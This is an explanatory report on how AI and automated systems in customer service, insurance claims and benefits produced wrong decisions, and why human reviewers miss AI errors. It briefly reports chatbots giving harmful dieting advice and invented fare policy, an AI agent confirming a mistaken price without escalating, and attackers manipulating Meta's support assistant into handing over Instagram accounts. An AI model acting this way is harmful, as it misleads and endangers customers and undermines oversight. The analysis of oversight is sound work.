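The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States had run a helpline for more than 20 years when it told its staff in March 2023 that the line would close. The staff had recently voted to form a union. The charity denied retaliating, and said that more callers were in crisis than its volunteers could safely help and that this exposed it to legal liability. NPR reported in May 2023 that the charity would direct people to Tessa, a chatbot that offered a short course on body image. The charity later said it had never meant Tessa to replace the helpline.

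Tessa had better evidence behind it than most customer service bots. Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues had tested it in a randomized trial with about 700 women at risk of an eating disorder (*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, 2022). After three and six months, the women who used it were less preoccupied with their weight and shape than women on a waiting list.

At the end of May 2023, days before the helpline was due to close, the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had given her dieting advice, including how to restrict calories. That advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa offline almost immediately. The researchers had tested the chatbot when it used only prewritten replies, but Cass, the company that ran it, had since added generative AI.

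The trial therefore did not cover the software that people were using in 2023. It also did not cover the helpline's job, because it tested a prevention course and people in crisis need something else. The charity said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that it had not seen such a reply before. This is weak reassurance, because someone who is already trying to eat less may not recognize the advice as a mistake, let alone report it. Nobody has established that the advice injured anyone. When the charity withdrew the chatbot, it had already decided to dismiss the people who could have taken over.

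*Moffatt v. Air Canada* concerns a much smaller loss. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused the claim, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts. An employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay.

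Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website and that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had said. In February 2024 tribunal member Christopher Rivers called the second argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. He also found that customers do not have to check one part of a company's website against another, according to PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?*, which cites the American Bar Association's analysis. He ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including C$651 in damages.

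Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system the chatbot was, so people who cite the case as a failure of generative AI are guessing. The case did not involve staff cuts, but it does show how a chatbot's error can reach a customer. The answer sounded like policy, it came through the company's own channel, and no employee saw it until Moffatt had paid. Few people would go to a tribunal over C$651, so many other customers may have accepted similar losses.

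In 2026, hackers hijacked Instagram accounts, including high-profile ones, through Meta's AI support assistant. Meta reported the breach in a notice to the state of Maine and blamed a bug, according to *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta’s AI chatbot* (Roth, 2026). Attackers were reportedly still taking over accounts a day after Meta said it had solved the problem (The Next Web, *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*).

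Moffatt received a wrong answer to a question, but the Instagram users lost control of their accounts without asking anything, because the assistant could change account details and did not properly check who was making the request. Giving an AI the power to act therefore puts people who never contact it at risk. Attackers also fool human support staff, so the case does not prove that people would have made fewer such errors. But an attacker who fools one employee has to start again with the next, whereas a software flaw works on every attempt until someone fixes it.

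In a smaller case in 2026, the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap sent a customer an email with a typo that made it look as if the price per roll would more than double. When the customer asked about it, an AI agent confirmed the wrong price instead of passing the question to a person. Mitchell reports that the company shut the agent down immediately, sent a correction and began reconsidering how to use AI in customer support. An employee could have made the same mistake, but one who knew that prices were going up by a few dollars would have had reason to doubt the email.

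### AI that helps the staff

Evidence for using AI in customer service is strongest where people still answer customers. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. The company introduced an AI assistant gradually from late 2020, which let the researchers compare agents who already had it with agents who did not. The assistant, built on an early GPT model, read each conversation and suggested replies, which the agents could use or ignore.

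Agents with the assistant solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced agents gained around 30 percent, and the quality of their work improved. The most experienced and most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The researchers think the assistant, which had learned from the best agents' conversations, passed on their methods. Customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often.

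A company could use those gains to cut staff. If agents solve 15 percent more problems per hour, the same number of problems takes 13 percent fewer hours (1 − 1/1.15). In the worked example, an AI that closed 40 percent of calls on its own saved only 7 percent of staff hours. The comparison mixes one company's results with invented numbers, and today's models are far stronger than the one in the study, so both figures could now be higher. Still, an AI that appears to do less of the work can save more of the staff's time. Assisting agents is also safer, because an agent sees each suggestion before the customer does.

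More recent results are similar but less rigorous. L'Oréal used AI tools to cut the time its advisers spend on a case by 64 percent, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). Advisers once had to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code, and can now do it by typing a request. The report describes no comparison group, and some of the gain may come from replacing a clumsy process that ordinary software could also have fixed.

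Most companies seem to have kept their service staff while adopting AI. In October 2025 Gartner surveyed 321 customer service leaders, and only 20 percent had reduced their headcount, TechSpot reports. The figure in Gartner's survey of large companies was 80 percent, but that survey counted reductions in any department, so the 20 percent figure is the better guide to customer service. This suggests that Commonwealth Bank and Klarna received so much attention partly because what they did was unusual.

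The 20 percent that cut staff were not necessarily wrong to do so, since some may have had an AI that did the work well. But Gartner predicts that half of the businesses that eliminated customer service jobs will refill them under new names by 2027. Mitchell also reports a Gartner finding that 91 percent of contact center leaders feel pressure to deploy AI, up from 77 percent in 2025.

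## How wrong decisions go unnoticed in automated claims handling

People whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim may be too ill to argue, or may not know that the decision was wrong. Some pay the bill themselves, and the error appears in the insurer's accounts as a saving. Mistakes with refunds are easier for a company to notice, because customers usually call back and the extra calls cost it money.

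Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a $5,000 claim, and an appeal costs it $500 to handle. If one in ten such claimants appeals and wins, each wrong refusal costs the insurer an average of $550 and saves it $5,000. More than 90 percent of these claimants would have to appeal and win before wrong refusals cost the insurer money. A wrong approval costs it the full $5,000. An insurer that adjusted an AI only to reduce its own costs would therefore make it refuse too many valid claims. Fines, lawsuits and lost customers can change this calculation, but only if someone discovers the errors.

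### What appeals can reveal

Outsiders learn about wrong refusals mainly through appeals. People often mistake the reversal rate, which is the share of appealed decisions that are overturned, for the share of all refusals that are wrong.

Let a be the share of refusals that claimants appeal, and r the reversal rate. If appeals are always decided correctly, every refusal falls into one of three groups:

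- a × r were appealed and overturned, so they were wrong.
- a × (1 − r) were appealed and upheld, so they were right.
- 1 − a were never appealed, so they could be either.

If every unappealed refusal was right, the share of wrong refusals is a × r. If every one was wrong, it is a × r + (1 − a). The true share, w, lies in between:

a × r ≤ w ≤ a × r + (1 − a)

With 10 percent of refusals appealed and 80 percent of those overturned, anywhere from 8 to 98 percent of refusals could be wrong. Where the true figure falls depends on the refusals that nobody appealed:

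| Unappealed refusals that were wrong | All refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 40% | 44% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 98% |

The reversal rate on appeal equals the true share of wrong refusals only if people who don't appeal have cases as strong as those who do. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make an estimate of 80 percent too high. But the sickest patients may have the strongest cases and the least energy to pursue them, which would make it too low. An insurer can check by asking independent experts to re-examine a random sample of unappealed refusals. A sample of 400 would estimate the share that were wrong to within about 5 percentage points.

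The assumption that appeals are decided correctly is also doubtful. An insurer may pay a weak claim because fighting it would cost more. A patient may send in medical records that the first reviewer never saw, so the refusal may have been reasonable at the time. If a quarter of the reversals had explanations like these, the lower limit would fall from 8 to 6 percent. Appeal bodies can also uphold wrong refusals, which raises the upper limit.

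In Medicare Advantage plans, private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance program that mainly serves older people. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that these insurers made nearly 50 million decisions in 2023 on whether to approve care in advance, and refused 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of the refusals and won more than 80 percent of those appeals. Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.

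By the formula, between about 10 and 98 percent of the refusals were wrong. The lower limit amounts to some 307,000 people. Wrong refusals made up between 0.6 and 6.2 percent of all decisions. The figures don't separate decisions that involved AI from those that didn't.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The best-known dispute over AI in claims handling concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, began managing this care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth Group bought the company in 2020.

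Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate and other patients or their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth uses the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to cut off care that patients need.

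Both sides agree that the tool makes forecasts. The plaintiffs say it compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients. It is a prediction model, not generative AI.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a guide that helps families and nursing facilities plan for a patient's discharge, for example by arranging care at home. According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other health professionals, handle the cases and can approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator is unsure that care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 doctors, and only these doctors can refuse care. UnitedHealth says the doctors judge each patient by Medicare's criteria without relying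 on nH Predict.

Even on this account, the forecast can affect who is refused care. Coordinators use it to help decide when to next review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility. Suppose the tool predicts 14 days for a patient who needs 20. A coordinator who schedules the review for day 14 may send the case to a doctor six days before the patient is ready to leave. The doctor could then refuse further care without seeing the forecast. UnitedHealth replies that coordinators set the dates by their own clinical judgment and that Medicare requires regular assessments. An early review also does no harm if the doctor decides correctly.

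The plaintiffs say the staff had little freedom to disagree with the tool. Citing an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, they allege that managers set a target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted number of days, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from it. Potter attributes the target to naviHealth's internal documents for 2023. UnitedHealth Group's *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025) denied the whole allegation without specifying which part was false.

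One percent of a 17-day forecast is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left coordinators almost no room for judgment. If it applied to an average over many patients, a coordinator could let one person stay longer if another left sooner, but would still face pressure to match the tool's forecasts overall.

A target like this would also make the tool's accuracy hard to check. If payment stops on the predicted day, most patients will leave at about that time, and the prediction will look correct in the records. A fair test would compare the forecasts with how long similar patients stayed when nobody was using the tool to manage their care.

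### The "90 percent error rate"

News reports and social media posts have often repeated the plaintiffs' allegation that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. The plaintiffs base the figure on their claim that more than 90 percent of refusals are reversed on appeal, either within the company or before an administrative law judge. They make that claim "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their clients believe but cannot yet prove.

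The plaintiffs say that 90 percent of appealed refusals are reversed and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. If both numbers are right, between 0.18 and 99.98 percent of all refusals were wrong, so the figures neither support nor rule out a 90 percent error rate. The 0.2 percent figure is doubtful because it comes from the health research group KFF's study of plans sold under the Affordable Care Act, which are a different kind of insurance. If the appeal rate is instead Potter's 12 percent, the range is 11 to 99 percent.

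UnitedHealth denies the 90 percent figure, which it says appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market. It also denies the plaintiffs' allegation that appeals reverse more than 80 percent of its refusals to approve care in advance.

The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth pays the few claims that get close to the end of the appeals process, so that no case reaches a court. If so, some reversals were tactical and don't show that the original refusal was wrong, which weakens the figure further. Even a correct figure for wrong refusals would describe UnitedHealth's whole process, including its doctors' decisions. An error rate for nH Predict itself would have to measure how far its forecasts were from the care that patients needed.

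UnitedHealth's rate of refusing care is better evidence for the plaintiffs. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) cites a 2024 report in which the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-acute care, which patients receive after a hospital stay, rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022.

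UnitedHealth refused 22.7 of every 100 requests in 2022, 14 more than in 2019. If the 2019 reviewers made no mistakes and patients' needs did not change, about 62 percent of the 2022 refusals were wrong. But if the 2019 reviewers approved a lot of unnecessary care, the later refusals could all have been right. UnitedHealth points out that Congress wanted Medicare Advantage insurers to control costs, which includes refusing unneeded care.

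The rise also can't be attributed to nH Predict, because UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures along with the tool. Post-acute care includes nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals, and naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either kind of hospital.

### What the court has decided

No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's care. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled on UnitedHealth's request to dismiss the case, which required him to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true and consider whether they would justify a lawsuit. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025), he found that federal Medicare law overrode five of the seven claims. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue because UnitedHealth's policy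 documents told customers that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions.

The judge also excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's appeals process, which none of them had done. They alleged that patients who won an appeal soon received another refusal, so a patient could win every appeal and still not get the care. One plaintiff, Frank Perry, went into post-acute care four times, and by the plaintiffs' account UnitedHealth ended his coverage each time, after about 19, 10, 12 and 14 days.

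The remaining dispute is about who made the decisions, not whether they were right. UnitedHealth could win or lose based on whether its doctors made the refusals, whether or not they were medically sound, so a verdict may leave the error rate unknown.

In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins decided which internal documents UnitedHealth must give the plaintiffs. The main items in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) were:

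| UnitedHealth must provide | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents that discuss or analyze nH Predict, including its purpose and development | The tool's data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
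| Savings it expected on post-acute care when it bought naviHealth | Its overall value, revenue and profits |
| Its AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and records of government investigations | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |

The staff records should help show whether the 1 percent target existed and whether anyone lost a job over it. Without the data and source code, the plaintiffs' experts will struggle to test the tool themselves. But if UnitedHealth ever measured the tool's accuracy, the order appears to cover those results. The company got an extra month, until 29 April, to deliver the documents because some records went back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

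In the autumn of 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence. The plaintiffs want the court's permission to represent everyone UnitedHealth refused to cover because of nH Predict. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 31 December to ask for it and set the trial for no earlier than about December 2027.

Those dates may have moved. In August UnitedHealth asked to add the defense that customers cannot claim they overpaid for insurance when regulators approved the price. The plaintiffs objected in their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the company had known for years that they were claiming overpayment. On 1 September Elkins allowed the defense, extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose new dates for the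 remaining deadlines, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). Potter reports that Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit.

### Cigna's PxDx

UnitedHealth says that its doctors review each case individually. Cigna, another large US insurer, also had doctors sign its refusals, but how much reviewing they did is disputed. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system, which is not generative AI, checks whether the codes for a claim's treatment and the patient's diagnosis are an accepted pair on the company's list. If they are not, the system marks the claim for refusal, and a doctor can then sign off a whole batch at once.

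In March 2023, ProPublica reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor can't read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the accuracy of these refusals depended almost entirely on the list.

Cigna said the system speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests and treatments, and doesn't stop anyone from getting care because the review takes place after treatment. The patient may still have to pay the bill. A simple rule can be right most of the time, and a doctor who spent ten minutes on each claim might reach the same answers.

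ProPublica also reported that Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal these refusals. If so, the other 95 percent would go unappealed, and the share of wrong refusals could fall anywhere in a range 95 percentage points wide, whatever the reversal rate. Patients sued in California, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of their case to continue. Potter reports that Cigna was still fighting the case in September 2026.

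### Michigan's false fraud findings

In the US state of Michigan, unlike in the lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Cigna, the authorities went back and checked the automated decisions. The state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to process benefits and detect fraud. MiDAS followed fixed rules and was not generative AI. Around the same time, the agency cut about 400 people, roughly a third of its staff. Unemployment had fallen since the recession, so the software was probably not the only reason for the cuts, but they left fewer people to check what it did.

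MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with employers' records. One of its methods spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period. If someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven, the system would divide $6,500 by 13 weeks and treat the person as having earned $500 in every week, including the weeks on benefits.

It then sent the person a short multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If nobody replied within ten days, the system could record fraud without any employee looking at the case. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, so someone accused of fraudulently collecting $2,000 in benefits owed $10,000 in total, plus interest. The state could collect by taking part of the person's wages or tax refund.

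The errors came to light slowly. People learned they had been accused of fraud when money went missing, and their lawyers began to see the same mistakes in case after case. Journalists reported on the problem, and in April 2015 a group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court. In August 2015 the agency stopped letting MiDAS make fraud findings on its own. This took nearly two years, even though people who lose part of a paycheck have a strong reason to complain. A patient whose insurer wrongly denies a claim may have much less evidence of a mistake.

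The agency later reviewed the fraud findings from those two years, including ones that nobody had appealed:

| Who made the finding | Fraud findings | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |
| All findings | 62,784 | about 70% |

Because the agency did not rely on appeals, these are true error rates for its fraud findings, and the formula's range isn't needed. A wrong finding here means that the person had not committed fraud, though some may still have been overpaid. The error rate was lower for cases that staff handled, but more than four in ten of those findings were still wrong. The lower rate suggests that people caught some errors, but staff may also have received different kinds of cases.

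Michigan's unemployment agency had an earlier warning when fraud findings rose about fivefold after MiDAS started, much as UnitedHealth's refusal rate rose after 2019. A sudden rise can mean that a new system is catching what staff used to miss, but a manager can check by re-examining a few hundred cases in the first month. The state had little financial reason to check, because the fund that received the penalties grew from about $3 million to more than $150 million within a few years.

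The state refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had falsely accused.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In January 2026 Medicare began a six-year trial of AI-assisted review in its traditional program, which until then had required advance approval for few services. The trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request.

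Medicare pays these companies a share of the spending they prevent. They earn more when they refuse more, whether or not the refusals are right, although Medicare also adjusts their pay for quality. The total saved in 2026 would therefore not show how well the AI works, because it would include money saved by wrong refusals.

Appeals will reveal even less here than in Medicare Advantage. A doctor whose request the company refuses can resubmit it as often as necessary, but a formal appeal is possible only if the doctor provides the treatment anyway and Medicare then declines to pay. If the doctor or the patient gives up after the first refusal, there is no appeal to count.

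Medicare could measure the errors by having independent clinicians re-examine random samples of approvals and first refusals, including refusals that nobody resubmitted. It could also compare treatment and patients' health in the six states with those in similar states outside the trial. A fall in unnecessary knee operations with no rise in untreated patients would be good evidence for the system.

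## Why human reviewers miss AI errors

UnitedHealth and Medicare both answer doubts about AI in claims handling by pointing out that only a doctor or another clinician can deny care. Firms in other industries similarly ask employees to approve or correct the AI's output. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74 percent of which rely mainly on human evaluation. But reviewers help only if they notice errors, and in Michigan 44 percent of the fraud findings with some staff involvement were still wrong.

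### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 percent of cases and a reviewer catches 80 percent of its errors, so 2 percent of final decisions are wrong. The firm then switches to an AI that is wrong in only 5 percent of cases. Because errors are now rarer, the reviewer pays less attention and catches only 40 percent of them. Customers now receive wrong decisions in 3 percent of cases, even though the new AI makes half as many errors.

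If e is the AI's error rate and c is the share of errors the reviewer catches,

share of wrong decisions = e × (1 − c)

| AI's error rate | Errors the reviewer catches | Wrong decisions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 200 |
| 5% | 80% | 100 |
| 5% | 60% | 200 |
| 5% | 40% | 300 |
| 1% | None | 100 |

When the AI's error rate halves, the reviewer can miss twice the share of errors before customers are worse off. Inattention matters less once the AI is very good. If an AI is wrong in 1 percent of cases and nobody checks it, fewer errors reach customers than with either reviewed system in the example.

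Reviewers also change right answers to wrong ones. If f is the share of right answers they spoil, the formula becomes

share of wrong decisions = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

If an AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, a reviewer who catches 40 percent of its errors but changes 2 percent of its right answers to wrong ones leaves 4.9 percent of decisions wrong, almost as many as the AI would alone. If the AI is wrong only 1 percent of the time, a reviewer who catches the same share of errors adds more errors than they remove once they spoil more than about one right answer in 250.

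### Why reviewers stop noticing

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analyzed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10 percent of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1 percent of them on average, and they missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. The students were not experts and were not checking an AI, but someone who reviews a good AI's work also sees long runs of cases with no errors.

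AI agents often ask a person's permission before they act, and users who see many of these requests start to approve them without reading them. Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell AI agents, have identified this "approval fatigue" as a core weakness, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Quotas can make proper checking impossible even for an alert reviewer. Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day to review 240 claim decisions, or 90 seconds each, and a proper check takes six minutes. The reviewer can check only 60 decisions and must approve the other 180 unchecked. Catching 80 percent of the errors in those 60 means catching about 20 percent overall. If the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, it makes 12 wrong decisions a day and about 10 of them get through, even though the firm's records will show that a person reviewed all 240.

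In a test with an AI as the reviewer, the share of errors caught depended on how many checks it could make. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 on short financial briefs, some containing one planted wrong figure. The model caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line in the companies' accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. The test didn't involve people, who might also get bored or stop early.

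Disagreeing with the AI usually takes more work than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A reviewer who overrules the AI may also have to justify the decision and will have to answer for it if the AI was right, while one who agrees with a wrong AI can blame the tool. A target of staying within 1 percent of the forecast, as alleged at UnitedHealth, would make disagreeing even riskier.

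Reviewers can also lose the skills they need to spot errors, because AI now does the work they used to practice on. Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the more an automated system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this observation to AI agents. Reviewers then fall back on shortcuts. Experienced software developers, for example, have assumed that code is correct because it passes its tests, and other users have taken fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. The paper's argument is based on other people's studies, some of which rely on users' self-reports.

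Research on human oversight mostly consists of artificial checking tasks or general arguments, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Experiments in which professionals do tasks close to their usual work therefore deserve the most weight.

### The recruiter experiment

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to choose which applicants for a software job to interview, judging only their mathematical ability. He built the 44 applications from an international survey of adults' skills, so he knew how good each applicant was at mathematics. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one of three AIs that were right about 75 percent, 85 percent or more than 99 percent of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The two less accurate AIs were conventional prediction models, not generative AI. Recruiters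 could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The results cover the last 32 applications, which followed a practice round with feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI the recruiters had | How often they followed it | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 72.3% |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 30 | 75.4% |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 | 74.4% |
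| Right over 99% of the time | 85% | 19 | 84.8% |

The experiment is good evidence that people put in less effort with a better AI, since recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75 percent AI. The evidence that they also made worse decisions is weak. The one-percentage-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua found a larger gap on a ten-point scale that accounted for recruiters' confidence, but that result is borderline statistically significant.

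Collins (2024) argues in *Human-AI collaboration* that the recruiters with the 85 percent AI would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had followed it. The figures imply that in every 100 applications they corrected about 8 of the AI's 15 errors but overturned about 18 of its 85 right answers. Collins concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He also quotes a popular account by Mollick in which recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with none, but the table does not show this.

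Collins also doubts that the result would replicate. Dell'Acqua described the better AI as performing "very well" and the other as performing "well", so the recruiters may have reacted to the wording rather than the accuracy figures. Collins's advice fits tasks where people have nothing to add. Recruiters can't learn much about mathematical ability from a short application, but a claims reviewer may be able to phone the hospital.

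### Doctors who review AI

Two experiments from 2025 found that doctors missed many errors in AI output. In one, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained errors. For each of these four, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to fix the problem adequately, and 35 to 45 percent sent the draft unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

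These doctors caught only 25 to 35 percent of the errors, although more than one draft in five had one. The rarity of errors therefore can't be the only reason reviewers miss them. If an AI was wrong in 5 percent of cases and reviewers caught 30 percent of its errors, 3.5 percent of decisions would still be wrong. The doctors knew that the messages were simulated and that no patient would suffer, so they may be more careful in their own clinics.

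A randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on what AI can do and how to judge its output. In the summer of 2025, they diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

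Doctors whose AI recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those who received error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the first group's cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether bad advice was worse than none. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but it didn't prevent the drop in scores.

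Experience also helps, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to win the radiologists' trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced.

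Other studies found much less overreliance, which is accepting AI output without the checking its error rate calls for. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output over evidence against it, and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to try hard. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), AI improved participants' overall performance, and about 7 percent of the time they accepted a wrong recommendation that led them into an error.

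The best recent example of successful review comes from cardiology. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, used the records of 107 patients who might have an inherited heart disease. Two of nine general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, a medical AI that Google built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Specialists compared the assessments without knowing which ones were made with AI. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1 percent of the assessments made with AI and 24.3 percent of those made without it, and important information missing from 17.8 and 37.4 percent, respectively.

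The cardiologists caught AMIE inventing or misreading facts in eight cases, and it often corrected itself when they challenged it. In another case, AMIE concluded that two measurements of a patient's heart contradicted each other. A cardiologist checked the chart and found that the patient had been treated between the two tests. The cardiologists could check the original test results and question the AI, which a reviewer with 90 seconds and a summary cannot do. The study doesn't give a catch rate, because nobody counted the AI errors that the cardiologists missed.

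In everyday practice, clinicians may also ignore AI more than they overtrust it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4 percent of the replies AI drafted for them between October 2023 and August 2024. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations with patients found that AI drafts often create more editing work than they save. These clinicians could discard a draft and write their own reply, but reviewers have no time to do that at a firm that has cut its staff to the number needed for checking.

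### How to tell whether a reviewer relies too much

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define overreliance by what people do rather than by how much they trust the AI. The simplest measure is how often a reviewer agrees with the AI, but this number is hard to interpret. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases and a reviewer changes 5 percent of its decisions (a 5 percent override rate). The reviewer may have corrected every error, or may have missed every error and changed an equal number of right answers to wrong ones, leaving 10 percent of decisions wrong.

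Agreement also doesn't show influence, because the reviewer may have reached the same answer independently. Researchers therefore often ask people for their own answer first and count how often they switch to the AI's. For numbers, they calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

If an adjuster values some damage at $4,000, the AI says $6,000 and the adjuster settles on $5,500, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.75. This is overreliance only if the AI's figure was wrong, so researchers have to know the right answer and measure responses to good and bad advice separately. One way to do this is to plant errors in the AI's advice.

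Language models make measurement harder because a long answer can be partly right. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a draft people change and whether they check its sources. Neither measure is enough alone, since a reviewer may rewrite a whole letter to improve its tone and leave a wrong amount in it. Ibrahim and colleagues also argue that better AI will not make the problem disappear, because as errors become rarer, the output becomes more convincing and the remaining errors are harder to spot.

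### When the organization relies too much

A reviewer who approves an AI's wrong refusal without reading it relies too much on the AI. An organization can make a similar mistake by setting staffing, quotas or targets on the assumption that review works. Careful reviewers can't make up for this because, under a quota of 240 decisions a day, for example, they don't have time to check each one properly.

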